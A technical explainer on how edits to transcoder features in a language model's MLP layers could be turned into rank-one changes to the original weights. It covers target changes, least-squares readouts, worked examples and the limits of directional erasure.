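# Translating transcoder features into edits of a language model's original weights

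## MLP weights, transcoders and what an edit is

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. Model-editing researchers try to change one piece of a model's knowledge or behaviour, without changing the rest, by altering some of those weights directly. Interpretability researchers look for "features", patterns of activity inside a model that a person can recognise and name. One of their tools is the transcoder, a second network that imitates one part of the model, the MLP layer, in a form that people can read.

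Researchers can easily change a transcoder feature by scaling it, switching it off or making it add something else to the output. But the transcoder is only a stand-in for the MLP, and the model runs on its original weights, which are not labelled by feature. Translating the edit means finding a change to those weights that has the same effect. No published study appears to carry out and test the whole translation, although most of the steps have been studied separately.

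### The MLP layer and its weights

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward layer"), which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps, for one token in one block, roughly as follows:

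x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre and the tokens before it)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

(Some model families, such as Pythia, run the two parts in parallel, but this doesn't affect anything below.) Since the layer's output is added to the stream, an edit to the layer adds an extra vector to the stream on some inputs. In most models, a normalisation step rescales the stream just before the MLP layer. From here on, x is the layer's input after that step.

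The layer itself is short to write down. Leaving out constant terms,

h = σ(W_in x)

MLP(x) = W_out h

The matrix W_in turns x into a longer vector, typically four times as long. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each coordinate separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. W_out brings the result back to the original length. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, x has 768 coordinates and h has 3,072. Each coordinate of h is a neuron. A neuron owns one row of W_in, which determines the inputs that activate it, and one column of W_out, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. If w_j is the j-th column of W_out, then

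MLP(x) = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + h_3 w_3 + …

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this sum as a memory. The rows of W_in are keys that match patterns in the text, and the columns of W_out are the values returned when a key matches. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated it most, and graduate students who looked for patterns in them found at least one for every key. One key in layer 6 responded to military "bases", and one in layer 16 to television shows. The values were harder to interpret, but some matched their keys closely. One column in layer 15 favoured the word "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 fragments that activated its neuron most.

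The results that complicate this picture matter more for editing. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, so a single neuron usually responds to several things. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least about 68% of cases, no single neuron's column ranked first the word that the layer's whole output favoured. Rewriting one column therefore changes a small part of many different sums. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole vector h as the key, instead of individual neurons, and its editing method, ROME, depends on this assumption.

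Most recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input rows. The neuron's activation is the dot product of the input with one row, multiplied by a smoothed ReLU of the dot product with the other. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that the key-value reading still applies, because the output is still a weighted sum of columns of W_out. However, a gated neuron does not respond to a single input direction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the sum and the difference of the two rows as the neuron's input directions.

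### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same general form as the layer it imitates, with many more hidden units, of which only a few are active at once. Those hidden units are its features. Feature i has an encoder direction e_i, a bias b_i and a decoder direction d_i:

z_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

TC(x) = z_1(x) d_1 + z_2(x) d_2 + … + b_dec

The dot product of x with the encoder direction, plus the bias, determines whether the feature fires and how strongly. The feature then adds its decoder direction to the output in proportion. The last term, b_dec, is a constant. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for every coordinate of x, which for GPT-2 small comes to 24,576 features standing in for 3,072 neurons. They trained the transcoder to minimise

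‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (z_1(x) + z_2(x) + …)

averaged over ordinary text, with the language model's own weights held fixed. The first term measures how badly the transcoder imitates the layer. The second is the total activation, and it drives most features to zero on any given input. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Many later transcoders drop the second term and simply keep the k largest activations, a rule known as TopK. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes a set of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B, published in 2025, with 131,072 features per layer and 128 active at a time.

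Dunefsky and colleagues picked a random feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to work out its meaning from weights and activations, without looking at the text that triggered it. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they checked the text, they found examples that fit the guess, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". In a separate blind rating of 50 random features from a larger model, they judged 41 interpretable.

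A transcoder uses the same equations as a sparse autoencoder but has a different training target. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector and reconstructs it, so its features describe what is present at one point in the model. A transcoder takes the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output, so each feature pairs a condition on x with a contribution to the output. This pairing makes transcoders attractive for editing. An encoder direction has the same number of entries as a row of W_in, and a decoder direction has the same number as a column of W_out. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's output would supply a direction to add, but no rule in terms of x for when to add it.

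*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduced a common variant, the skip transcoder, which adds a linear term W_skip x to the output of the features. This term lowers the imitation error without making the features less interpretable. However, a feature edit cannot change the part of the layer's computation that the linear term captures, because that part does not belong to any feature.

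*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in this kind of transcoder takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. Translating one such feature into a weight edit would mean editing several MLP layers together.

If a transcoder feature is equivalent to a single neuron in the original layer, one can edit it by changing that neuron's row or column of weights. Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder features have no similar neuron in that layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* nevertheless argues that many features are essentially neurons, and gives an example of a feature and a neuron that each respond to both "red" and "transparent". These claims are compatible, and the features that match neurons deserve separate treatment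 because they are easier to translate.

### Rank-one matrices

An edit to a weight matrix W replaces it with W + Δ, where Δ has the same shape. The simplest useful Δ is a rank-one matrix, which one builds from two vectors u and v by multiplying every entry of u by every entry of v. The notation is u vᵀ. Take u = (2, 1) and v = (3, 0, −1):

```
u vᵀ  =  [ 6   0  −2 ]
         [ 3   0  −1 ]
```

This matrix maps the input (1, 5, 2) to (2, 1), which is u itself, because the dot product of v with the input is 3 − 2 = 1. For the input (1, 5, 3), the dot product is zero and so is the result. For (0, 4, 1), the dot product is −1 and the result is (−2, −1). A rank-one update thus adds a multiple of u to the output, and the multiple is the dot product of v with the input, which measures how far the input points along v. A low-rank update is a sum of a few rank-one updates.

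A rank-one update can change all of the roughly 2.36 million entries of W_out in GPT-2 small, but specifying it takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

Transcoder features have nearly the same structure. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes explicit that, leaving out biases, feature i contributes the rank-one matrix d_i e_iᵀ applied to x when e_i · x is positive, and nothing otherwise. A multiple of that matrix can't simply be added to the model's weights, for two reasons. First, a plain matrix has no threshold, so on inputs with a negative dot product it would subtract d_i where the feature would do nothing, just as the third input above produced −u. Second, the shapes differ. In GPT-2 small, d_i e_iᵀ is 768 by 768 and acts on x, whereas W_out is 768 by 3,072 and acts on h, after the nonlinearity.

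### How researchers score an edit

The standard measures of an edit come from work on editing facts. In one example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to state, falsely, that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the prompt that defined the edit. Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, which many papers call "locality", is the degree to which unrelated knowledge and behaviour stay unchanged. The informative test cases are close neighbours, in this example other physicists such as Robert Millikan. Two of the rival methods they tested made the model describe Millikan, as well as Curie, as a medical scientist.

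A single score can be misleading. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J reached 100% efficacy and 96.6% generalisation, but the share of neighbour prompts on which the model still preferred the right answer fell from 83% to about 10%. Scoring rules also vary. On Meng and colleagues' CounterFact benchmark, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On another benchmark, zsRE, *MetaKE* (2026) requires the new answer to be the model's top choice, and scores specificity against the model's own top choice before the edit.

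In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an unedited Llama 3 8B 2,000 zsRE questions meant for testing specificity. The model's answers agreed with the benchmark's in only about a third of cases. A common token-by-token score was 40.6% on the questions where the two agreed and 37.6% where they did not, so it barely depended on whether the model knew the answer. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit. Their baseline is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

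The self-comparison suits feature edits because a feature, such as a semicolon detector, often has no right answer to check against. The three measures can still be adapted. Efficacy is whether the output changes as intended where the feature fires, generalisation is whether it does so on text that wasn't used to compute the edit, and specificity is whether predictions stay the same where the feature is inactive.

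### Why change the original weights at all

Researchers usually make feature edits while the model runs. The software package *circuit-tracer*, for example, sets transcoder features to chosen values and shows how the output changes. *SCAN* (2026) edits the transcoder's decoder directions to change a fact, then adds the difference between the transcoder's old and new outputs to the model's activations, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Both approaches keep the transcoder in use, and transcoders are large. With the dimensions given above for Llama 3.1 8B, and 4,096 coordinates in x, the encoder and decoder directions for one layer contain about 1.07 billion numbers, compared with 8 billion in the whole model. Replacing the MLP layer with the transcoder is worse, because the transcoder imitates the layer imperfectly. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this to one layer of a small model in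 *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, the model's loss rose to that of a checkpoint with a quarter of the training.

The transcoder is no longer needed after a weight edit. The edited matrix has the same shape as the original, so the model runs at the same speed. The edit also persists when someone copies the weights to another machine or loads them in different software.

Editing the weights saves little computation with a ReLU transcoder, because running one edited feature alongside the model takes only a dot product and a vector addition per token. The saving is larger with TopK, because whether one feature counts as active depends on all the others. Persistence seems a stronger reason than speed to edit the weights, since a run-time edit is separate code that somebody has to install each time and can forget to install.

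Moving an edit from the transcoder into the original weights makes it less isolated. In the transcoder, the edit sits in a single labelled unit that anyone can inspect, turn down or delete. A rank-one update generally spreads it over a whole weight matrix that the model also uses for other things. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives some idea of how much this spreading can harm the model's other predictions. It compares two ways of making a model favour a chosen token: writing the association into one hidden unit, and applying a closed-form rank-one update in the style of ROME. Bringing the token into the model's top ten raised the loss on other text by 0.0016 nats with the single unit and by 0.0681 nats with the rank-one update, about forty times as much. Neither edit came from a transcoder, and the single-unit method uses up a spare unit, so the ratio may not hold for feature edits.

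The update can sometimes be separated from the weights again. Anyone who kept u and v can subtract it, and anyone who has the original weights can find it by subtracting them from the edited ones. Someone with only the edited weights has a single matrix in which nothing marks the update. The transcoder does not help much, because it was trained to imitate the layer as it was before the edit.

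## What the edited weights have to reproduce

An edit to a transcoder turns TC into a new function, TC′. The difference between the two on an input x,

T(x) = TC′(x) − TC(x)

is the target change. The edited weights should make the layer compute

MLP(x) + TC′(x) − TC(x)

on every input. Anything the edit leaves alone appears in both TC and TC′ and cancels, including the other features, the constant b_dec and, in a skip transcoder, the linear term. If the edit concerns one feature, T(x) depends only on that feature's encoder direction, bias and decoder direction.

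Researchers already add this difference to MLP outputs while a model runs. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. They found features for the planned word, set them to zero or multiplied them by five, and added the resulting T(x) to the real MLP's output. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely on prompts a model had got right, and multiplying them made it more likely on prompts a model had got wrong. So the target change can move behaviour in the expected direction when separate code supplies it exactly, but a weight edit has to produce it from the layer's own neurons.

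### Patching the difference or replacing the layer

Installing TC′ in place of the MLP would be simpler, but it would discard everything the transcoder fails to capture. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this part a symbol, e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x), and tracks it separately. Substituting it into the formula above gives

MLP(x) + TC′(x) − TC(x) = TC′(x) + e(x)

Patching the difference is therefore the same as running the edited transcoder and adding back the original transcoder's error, e(x). If the edit changes nothing (TC′ = TC), the patched layer is exactly the original MLP, while the replaced layer is off by e(x).

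That error can cause a model to fail even when the reconstruction is almost perfect. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied robot-control models using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. At layer 16 of the model OpenVLA, their autoencoder accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the activations, yet substituting its reconstruction cut the robot's success rate from 68% to 0%. OpenVLA chooses each action as a series of tokens, so a small error can make it choose the wrong token, and the mistakes compound as the robot moves. A second model, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate above 95% after the same substitution. For their feature edits, Jin and colleagues added to the activations only the difference that the edit made to the reconstruction.

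Results for transcoders vary as widely. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about 50% of prompts, from a set that excluded the easiest predictions. Adding back the error terms for a given prompt, with attention and normalisation held fixed, restored the outputs exactly. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 97% to 99% agreement for four Qwen-3 models, on prompts that end partway through a fixed answer format. The error introduced by replacement evidently depends a great deal on the model and the text, but patching the difference avoids it in every case.

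Keeping e(x) also keeps any part of the feature's effect that the transcoder missed. If the MLP adds 10 units along d_i and the transcoder accounts for 8 of them, removing the feature leaves 2 behind. Such edits can also be weak. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) copied the activations of five sparse-autoencoder features from one prompt into another, left the reconstruction error in place, and checked whether GPT-2 switched to the first prompt's verb. With a standard autoencoder the success rate on 512 prompts was zero, and with the best variant it averaged about 9%. The choice of five features may be as good an explanation for these low rates as the retained error. Either way, a weight edit that reproduces T(x) perfectly can still fail to remove the behaviour.

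### Four edits to a feature

In the original transcoder, feature i contributes z_i(x) d_i. Subtracting that from its contribution after the edit gives the target change.

| Edit | Contribution after the edit | Target change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | 0 | −z_i(x) d_i |
| Rescale it by s | s z_i(x) d_i | (s − 1) z_i(x) d_i |
| Rewrite its decoder direction as d_i + δ | z_i(x) (d_i + δ) | z_i(x) δ |
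| Change its encoder direction to e_i′ or its bias to b_i′ | ReLU(e_i′ · x + b_i′) d_i | [ReLU(e_i′ · x + b_i′) − ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)] d_i |

Removal, rescaling and decoder rewriting all produce a change of the form z_i(x) u, where u is a fixed vector. Removal and rescaling are special cases of decoder rewriting, with δ = −d_i and δ = (s − 1) d_i respectively. The scalar z_i(x) is zero on most inputs and otherwise sets the size of the change, so none of these edits has any effect where the feature is inactive. Rescaling therefore cannot introduce a feature into text that lacked it. The run-time edits in *SCAN* are decoder rewrites in which an optimiser chooses δ.

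Edits to several features add up. If the features' gates differ, each edit contributes its own term z_i(x) u_i, and the natural translation is a low-rank update with one rank-one term per feature.

Changing the encoder or bias also changes the output by a scalar times a fixed vector, but the scalar is now a difference of two ReLU functions. Where both versions of the feature fire, it equals (e_i′ − e_i) · x + b_i′ − b_i. Where only the old version fires, the edit removes the feature, and where only the new version fires, it adds the feature. Lowering the bias alone by c changes the output by −min(z_i(x), c) d_i, which depends only on the old activation. Raising it by c, however, makes the feature fire on inputs that previously fell just short of the threshold. The old activation z_i(x) is zero both on these inputs and on those where the feature should remain inactive, so it can't be used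 to separate them.

Run-time tools often set a feature to a chosen value c instead. The target change is then (c − z_i(x)) d_i, which is the removal −z_i(x) d_i plus the constant vector c d_i. A bias on the layer's output can add the constant vector, so only the removal needs a gate.

For a TopK transcoder, the definition has to specify whether the edit comes before or after the transcoder selects the k largest activations. The formulas in the table hold if the researcher changes the activation after selection. Deleting the feature before selection lets another feature take its place, which adds that feature's contribution to T(x). Editing after selection is better suited to translation because it involves only one feature.

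The rescaling formula is linear in s, but the model's response need not be. Mao and colleagues scaled the features that a model uses to extract and recall facts about a user. In Qwen-3 4B, recall was 83.8% at normal activation, 21.8% at five times normal and 86.6% at ten times. A good translation should reproduce this erratic behaviour too, because it is judged against the model with T(x) patched in.

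### The gate and the output weights

Replacing W_out with W_out + ΔW adds ΔW h to the layer's output. If ΔW is the rank-one matrix u rᵀ, the added vector is (r · h) u. The fixed vector u causes no trouble, since the researcher can copy it straight from the table. The update reproduces the target change exactly if

r · h = z_i(x)

on every input. The left side is a weighted sum of neuron activations, with no threshold after the sum. Each neuron has already passed through a nonlinearity, so r · h is not simply linear in x, but the weights in r have to make it vanish wherever the feature is silent.

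Sometimes no choice of r can do this, even with a perfect transcoder. Take a layer with two ReLU neurons, whose columns of W_out are w_1 and w_2, and let W_in be the identity matrix, so that h = x on the three inputs below. A transcoder can imitate the layer on all three with one active feature each:

```
Input   h        ReLU(x1 − x2)   ReLU(x2 − x1)   ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
A       (1, 0)         1               0                 0
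B       (0, 1)         0               1                 0
C       (1, 1)         0               0                 1
```

The three features have decoder directions w_1, w_2 and w_1 + w_2, so the transcoder's outputs match the layer's exactly. The sparsity penalty favours giving C its own feature, because that takes a total activation of 1 instead of 2. Removing the third feature sets a target change of zero on A and B, and −(w_1 + w_2) on C. But h on C is the sum of h on A and h on B, so any ΔW that adds nothing on A and B also adds nothing on C. No change to W_out can therefore reproduce the removal unless w_1 + w_2 is zero.

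In a real layer, r has more entries to set (3,072 in GPT-2 small), but it also has to give the right value on each of the many millions of tokens the model reads. An exact match is therefore unlikely unless the feature closely follows a neuron or a simple combination of neurons.

*Weights Read and Write Features* tests a related edit that omits the gate. It trains a transcoder on a single weight matrix, so that each part d_i e_iᵀ has the same shape as the matrix, and deletes selected parts from the original matrix. It scores each deletion by its effect on the features of a separately trained sparse autoencoder. The intended features received only about 1% to 5% of the total effect, which was 2 to 4.3 times their share under random deletions. The score covers only tokens where the intended features fire, so it misses any harm on other tokens, where the missing gate should matter most.

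### How this differs from steering and fine-tuning

The simplest form of steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations during inference. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to changing a bias, so the weights can reproduce it exactly. But the bias change applies to every token, whereas T(x) is zero wherever the feature is inactive and the intervention leaves it inactive.

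Another common edit erases a direction. For a vector d of length one, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows how to build the erasure into the weights by replacing W_out with W_out − d dᵀ W_out. The strength of this rank-one update varies with the input, but it depends on the layer's whole output along d, not on the activation of one feature. Suppose d is also the decoder direction of feature i, and on one input the feature adds 3 units along d while the rest of the layer adds −1. Removing the feature subtracts 3, but erasing the direction subtracts 2. On another input, where the feature is inactive and the rest of the layer adds 2, the erasure still subtracts 2, although the target change is zero.

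Some newer methods make the edit depend on the input in other ways. *WAQS* (2026) derives a steering rule whose shift is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, so it folds exactly into the weights. This is possible because the rule, unlike a transcoder feature, has no threshold. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into rank-one updates and chooses each update's input direction so that it acts mostly on relevant inputs. These updates are close in form to the edits considered here, but a steering vector has no activation function z_i(x) to specify how much the update should add on each input.

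Fine-tuning also produces a fixed change to the weights, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes, and that change could be the same matrix as a feature edit. But fine-tuning towards a behaviour succeeds if the final predictions are right on the training examples, whichever layer or mechanism produces them, whereas a feature edit has to match T(x) at one layer, including on text where the final prediction would not reveal a mismatch.

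Edited weights act at every token, and attention in later layers responds to the change, so published run-time experiments do not always show what a weight edit will do. *circuit-tracer* lets the user change a feature at one chosen token, and Mao and colleagues held attention patterns fixed during their interventions. The right reference for a weight edit is a run that adds T(x) at every position and freezes nothing.

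### Hard cases

If a feature fires on nearly every token and its activation is nearly constant, removing it amounts to changing a bias, which is easy. It is harder to decide what "removing the feature" means. If a feature always fires, raising its bias by c and subtracting c d_i from b_dec leaves the transcoder's output unchanged, but removing the feature now subtracts (z_i(x) + c) d_i instead of z_i(x) d_i. Two transcoders that compute the same function can thus give different target changes. The sparsity penalty favours the version with the smaller activation, but that is a training convention rather than a fact about the MLP. Features that fire on nearly every token also leave almost no inactive tokens on which to measure specificity. *Weights Read and Write Features* excluded features that fire on 20% of tokens or more. For a dense feature, the sensible check is to compare the actual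 change with T(x) on every token.

Two features that always fire together raise a similar problem. Suppose z_j(x) = a z_i(x) on every input. Together they contribute z_i(x) (d_i + a d_j), and imitating the MLP constrains only that sum. Adding a vector v to d_i and subtracting v/a from d_j gives an equally good transcoder in which removing feature i has a different effect. The definition still gives a target change for removing feature i from each transcoder, but that target reveals little about the model. Removing both features is well defined, with target change −z_i(x) (d_i + a d_j), and still needs only one gate. If the features fire on the same tokens but in varying proportions, the separate edits are meaningful again, though r then has to distinguish the features by strength alone.

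When a feature has a near-duplicate, the definition gives a clear answer, but it may not be the one the researcher wanted. Say two features have almost the same decoder direction and activations of 3 and 2. Removing the first takes away 3 of the 5 units along that direction, and the second keeps firing. A weight edit that does precisely this is a correct translation, even if the model's behaviour barely changes. Something similar happens on a larger scale when models spread a task over many features. Mao and colleagues removed features involved in extracting facts and measured how much more the probability of the model's preferred token rose or fell than when they removed random features. The difference levelled off after about 20 features in Qwen-3 4B, but in Qwen-3 8B it kept growing, from 0.13 with 5 features to 0.36 with 100. Those features sit in several layers and need not be duplicates,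 but in both cases the researcher has to choose the whole group before computing T(x).

Near-duplicates can also make a bad translation look good. The hidden activations h are probably similar whichever feature an input triggers, so an r fitted to the first feature is likely to also respond to the second. The weight edit would then suppress both and score higher than the exact edit on a test of behaviour alone. The extra suppression is an error when the edit is measured against T(x). A researcher who wants to remove both features can include both in the target.

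## Rank-one changes to the output weights

Usually no r makes r · h exactly equal to z_i(x), so a sensible choice is the r that brings them closest on ordinary text. The derivation below applies ordinary least squares to the definitions in the last section. How well the update works on a real feature depends on how well the layer's neurons can predict that feature, which has to be measured.

### The least-squares update

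Write E[·] for the average over all tokens in a large sample of ordinary text. For an edit with target change z_i(x) δ, choose the ΔW that minimises

E‖ΔW h − z_i δ‖²

This is a quadratic function of the entries of ΔW. Setting its derivative to zero gives

ΔW E[h hᵀ] = δ E[z_i hᵀ]

The matrix E[h hᵀ] is the second-moment matrix C. Its entry in row j and column k is the average of h_j h_k, so it records which neurons are active together, and how strongly. If C has an inverse, the solution is

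ΔW = δ rᵀ, with r = C⁻¹ E[h z_i]

ΔW has rank one because every target is a multiple of the same vector δ, even though the problem did not constrain its rank. The derivation does not depend on how the layer computes h, so it also holds for gated MLPs. Meng and colleagues use least squares similarly in ROME, with C estimated from Wikipedia text, but ROME also requires an exact match at one chosen hidden vector.

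One of the three factors, δ, comes from the table of edits. The vector E[h z_i] is the average of the hidden activations, weighted by the feature's activation. Tokens where the feature is inactive contribute nothing to this average, so neurons that are active when the feature fires get large entries. But a neuron that is active on nearly every token also gets a large entry, even though it carries little information about the feature.

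Multiplying by C⁻¹ corrects for this. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that, in edits to facts, C⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which many existing hidden vectors lie and amplifies those in which few lie. The update then responds mostly to what distinguishes the feature's tokens from other text.

The readout vector r depends on the feature but not on δ, so the same fit works for removing the feature, rescaling it or rewriting its decoder direction. For a change to the encoder direction or bias, the difference between the new and old activations replaces z_i, and δ is d_i.

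Since the update only ever adds multiples of δ, it can go wrong in the amount it adds but not in the direction:

E‖ΔW h − z_i δ‖² = ‖δ‖² E[(r · h − z_i)²]

Making no edit at all would leave an error of ‖δ‖² E[z_i²]. Dividing the one by the other gives the unexplained share,

U = E[(r · h − z_i)²] / E[z_i²]

which is 0 for a perfect translation and 1 for an update that achieves nothing. A researcher can compute U before choosing an edit, because δ has cancelled.

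U also determines how strong the edit is. The least-squares solution satisfies

E[z_i (r · h)] = (1 − U) E[z_i²]

so, averaged over tokens with most weight on those where the feature is most active, the update delivers a fraction 1 − U of the target. A poor fit therefore makes the edit too weak where the feature fires, as well as letting it leak onto tokens where the feature is silent. Dividing the update by 1 − U restores the average strength, but the leaks grow by the same factor.

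### A worked example

The two-neuron layer from the last section is small enough to solve by hand. W_in is the identity matrix, the nonlinearity is ReLU, and the three inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) are equally likely. The feature has encoder direction e = (1, 1) and bias b = −1, so it fires only on (1, 1). Averaging over the three inputs gives

```
C  =  1/3 × [ 2  1 ]        C⁻¹  =  [  2  −1 ]
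            [ 1  2 ]                [ −1   2 ]

E[h z]  =  (1/3, 1/3)       r  =  C⁻¹ E[h z]  =  (1/3, 1/3)
```

The update δ rᵀ then adds these multiples of δ:

```
Input     h         Wanted (z)     Delivered (r · h)
(1, 0)    (1, 0)        0                1/3
(1, 1)    (1, 1)        1                2/3
(0, 1)    (0, 1)        0                1/3
```

Each amount is off by 1/3, so the mean squared error is 1/9. The mean of z² is 1/3, which makes U 1/3. As the formula predicts, the edit reaches two thirds of its intended strength on the input where the feature fires. It also adds an unwanted δ/3 on each of the other inputs.

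In this case C⁻¹ leaves the direction of E[h z] unchanged. It matters more for the feature ReLU(x1 − x2), which fires only on (1, 0). For this feature, E[h z] is (1/3, 0), which is nonzero only for the first neuron. That neuron is just as active on (1, 1), so the best multiple of E[h z] leaves half of the squared target unexplained. Multiplying E[h z] by C⁻¹ gives r = (2/3, −1/3). The negative weight on the second neuron partly cancels the response to (1, 1), reducing the unexplained share to one third.

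Most transcoder features fire on far fewer than one token in three, which weakens the update. Suppose (1, 1) occurs with probability p and the other two inputs share the rest equally. The update then delivers 4p/(1 + 3p) of δ on (1, 1). For p = 1/3 this is the two thirds found above, but for p = 0.01 it is about 4%, because a larger edit would add more error on the other 99% of inputs than it would remove on the 1%. A real layer has thousands of neurons and may separate a rare feature cleanly, which would avoid the problem. Where it can't, the researcher has to decide how much leakage to accept, and can adjust it by giving tokens on which the feature fires more weight in the averages.

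MEMIT, a method for inserting many facts at once, involves a similar choice. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced it, weights the statistics of ordinary text against the new facts using a "covariance adjustment factor" of 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

If the layer has an output bias, the researcher can change that too, which amounts to giving h an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The translation then becomes exact on the three inputs above, because r = (1, 1) with −δ added to the bias gives 0, 1 and 0. This works only because e · x + b is never negative on those inputs, so the feature's ReLU has no effect. If (0, 0) is added as a fourth equally likely input, the best fit leaves a quarter unexplained, compared with a third for W_out alone. Many recent models have no output bias, and in a layer with thousands of neurons one more adjustable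 number will usually matter less than it does here.

### Estimating the readout from real text

C is an n-by-n matrix built by adding up terms of the form h hᵀ, so it has an inverse only if the text sample contains at least n linearly independent hidden vectors h. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, work out this minimum for closed-form edits to facts, which invert much the same matrix. It is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. By the same argument, it is 3,072 for GPT-2 small.

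MEMIT's original procedure ran about 44 million tokens through the model for each edited layer, which took a total of 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues found that about 32,000 tokens, twice the minimum, gave nearly identical editing results on that model. With only the minimum, editing performance dropped, and the matrix for Llama 2 7B sometimes had no inverse. Llama 2 needed about ten times the minimum to reliably match the original procedure's results.

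Feature edits probably need more text than this, because they require a good estimate of E[h z_i] as well as C. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, a sample of 32,000 tokens contains about three firings. Collecting extra tokens on which the feature fires, and weighting them to match their frequency in ordinary text, is more efficient than enlarging the whole sample. C has to be computed with the same weights, or the two averages will be over different distributions of text.

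Even when C is invertible, it can be too close to singular for the result to be reliable. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) warns that inverting such a matrix can produce large numerical errors. The problem comes from directions along which h is almost always close to zero. If h has an average squared size of 0.0001 along one of C's principal directions, C⁻¹ multiplies that component of E[h z_i] by 10,000, including any sampling noise in it. The resulting r may fit the sample well but still add a huge multiple of δ when unusual text gives h a sizable component in that direction.

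The standard remedy is a ridge term, a penalty on the size of the update. Minimising

E‖ΔW h − z_i δ‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, gives

r = (C + λI)⁻¹ E[h z_i]

With λ = 0.01, the multiplier falls from 10,000 to about 99 in the rare direction, but only from 1 to 0.99 in a direction where the average squared size is 1. A small ridge term therefore suppresses the unreliable parts of r and barely changes the rest. Gupta and colleagues fixed their failures on Llama 2 by adding a small regularisation term to the closed-form solution. The ridge term also weakens the edit slightly, and the identity linking U to the edit's strength no longer holds exactly.

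Held-out text should be used to choose λ and measure U. Because r has 3,072 adjustable numbers, it can match z_i perfectly on 3,072 tokens with linearly independent hidden vectors, even if z_i has no real relationship to those vectors.

Inverting a large square matrix is the slowest step of the weight update in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. For feature edits, the matrix to invert is C + λI, which doesn't depend on the feature. The researcher can therefore invert it once per layer and reuse the inverse, so each new feature needs only its own E[h z_i].

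### A cruder update that uses only the decoder

There is a way to remove a feature without any text sample. Let d̂ be the decoder direction d_i scaled to length one, and replace W_out with

(I − d̂ d̂ᵀ) W_out = W_out − d̂ (W_outᵀ d̂)ᵀ

This is the directional erasure from the last section, with the feature's decoder vector d_i as the direction. It removes everything the output weights write along d_i, including contributions from other features. It does not remove any constant that the layer's output bias adds along d_i.

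For comparison with least squares, write the same update as δ rᵀ with δ = −d_i. Its readout is

r = W_outᵀ d_i / ‖d_i‖²

so r · h is the layer's whole output along d_i, measured in units of d_i. If the transcoder is accurate, that output is a sum of feature contributions. When the decoder directions have length one, and leaving constants aside,

r · h ≈ z_i + the sum of z_j (d_j · d_i) over all the other features j

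The projection therefore picks up the right activation plus a share of every other feature whose decoder is not perpendicular to d_i.

Suppose feature j has a unit decoder direction whose dot product with d̂ is 0.3, and it fires with activation 10 while feature i is silent. The target change on this token is zero, so feature j should still contribute 10 d_j to the output, but the projection leaves 10 d_j − 3 d̂. This contribution keeps about 95% of its original length (√(100 − 9) ≈ 9.5), but a later layer that reads along d̂ loses all 3 units. If the dot product were −0.3, the projection would add 3 units instead.

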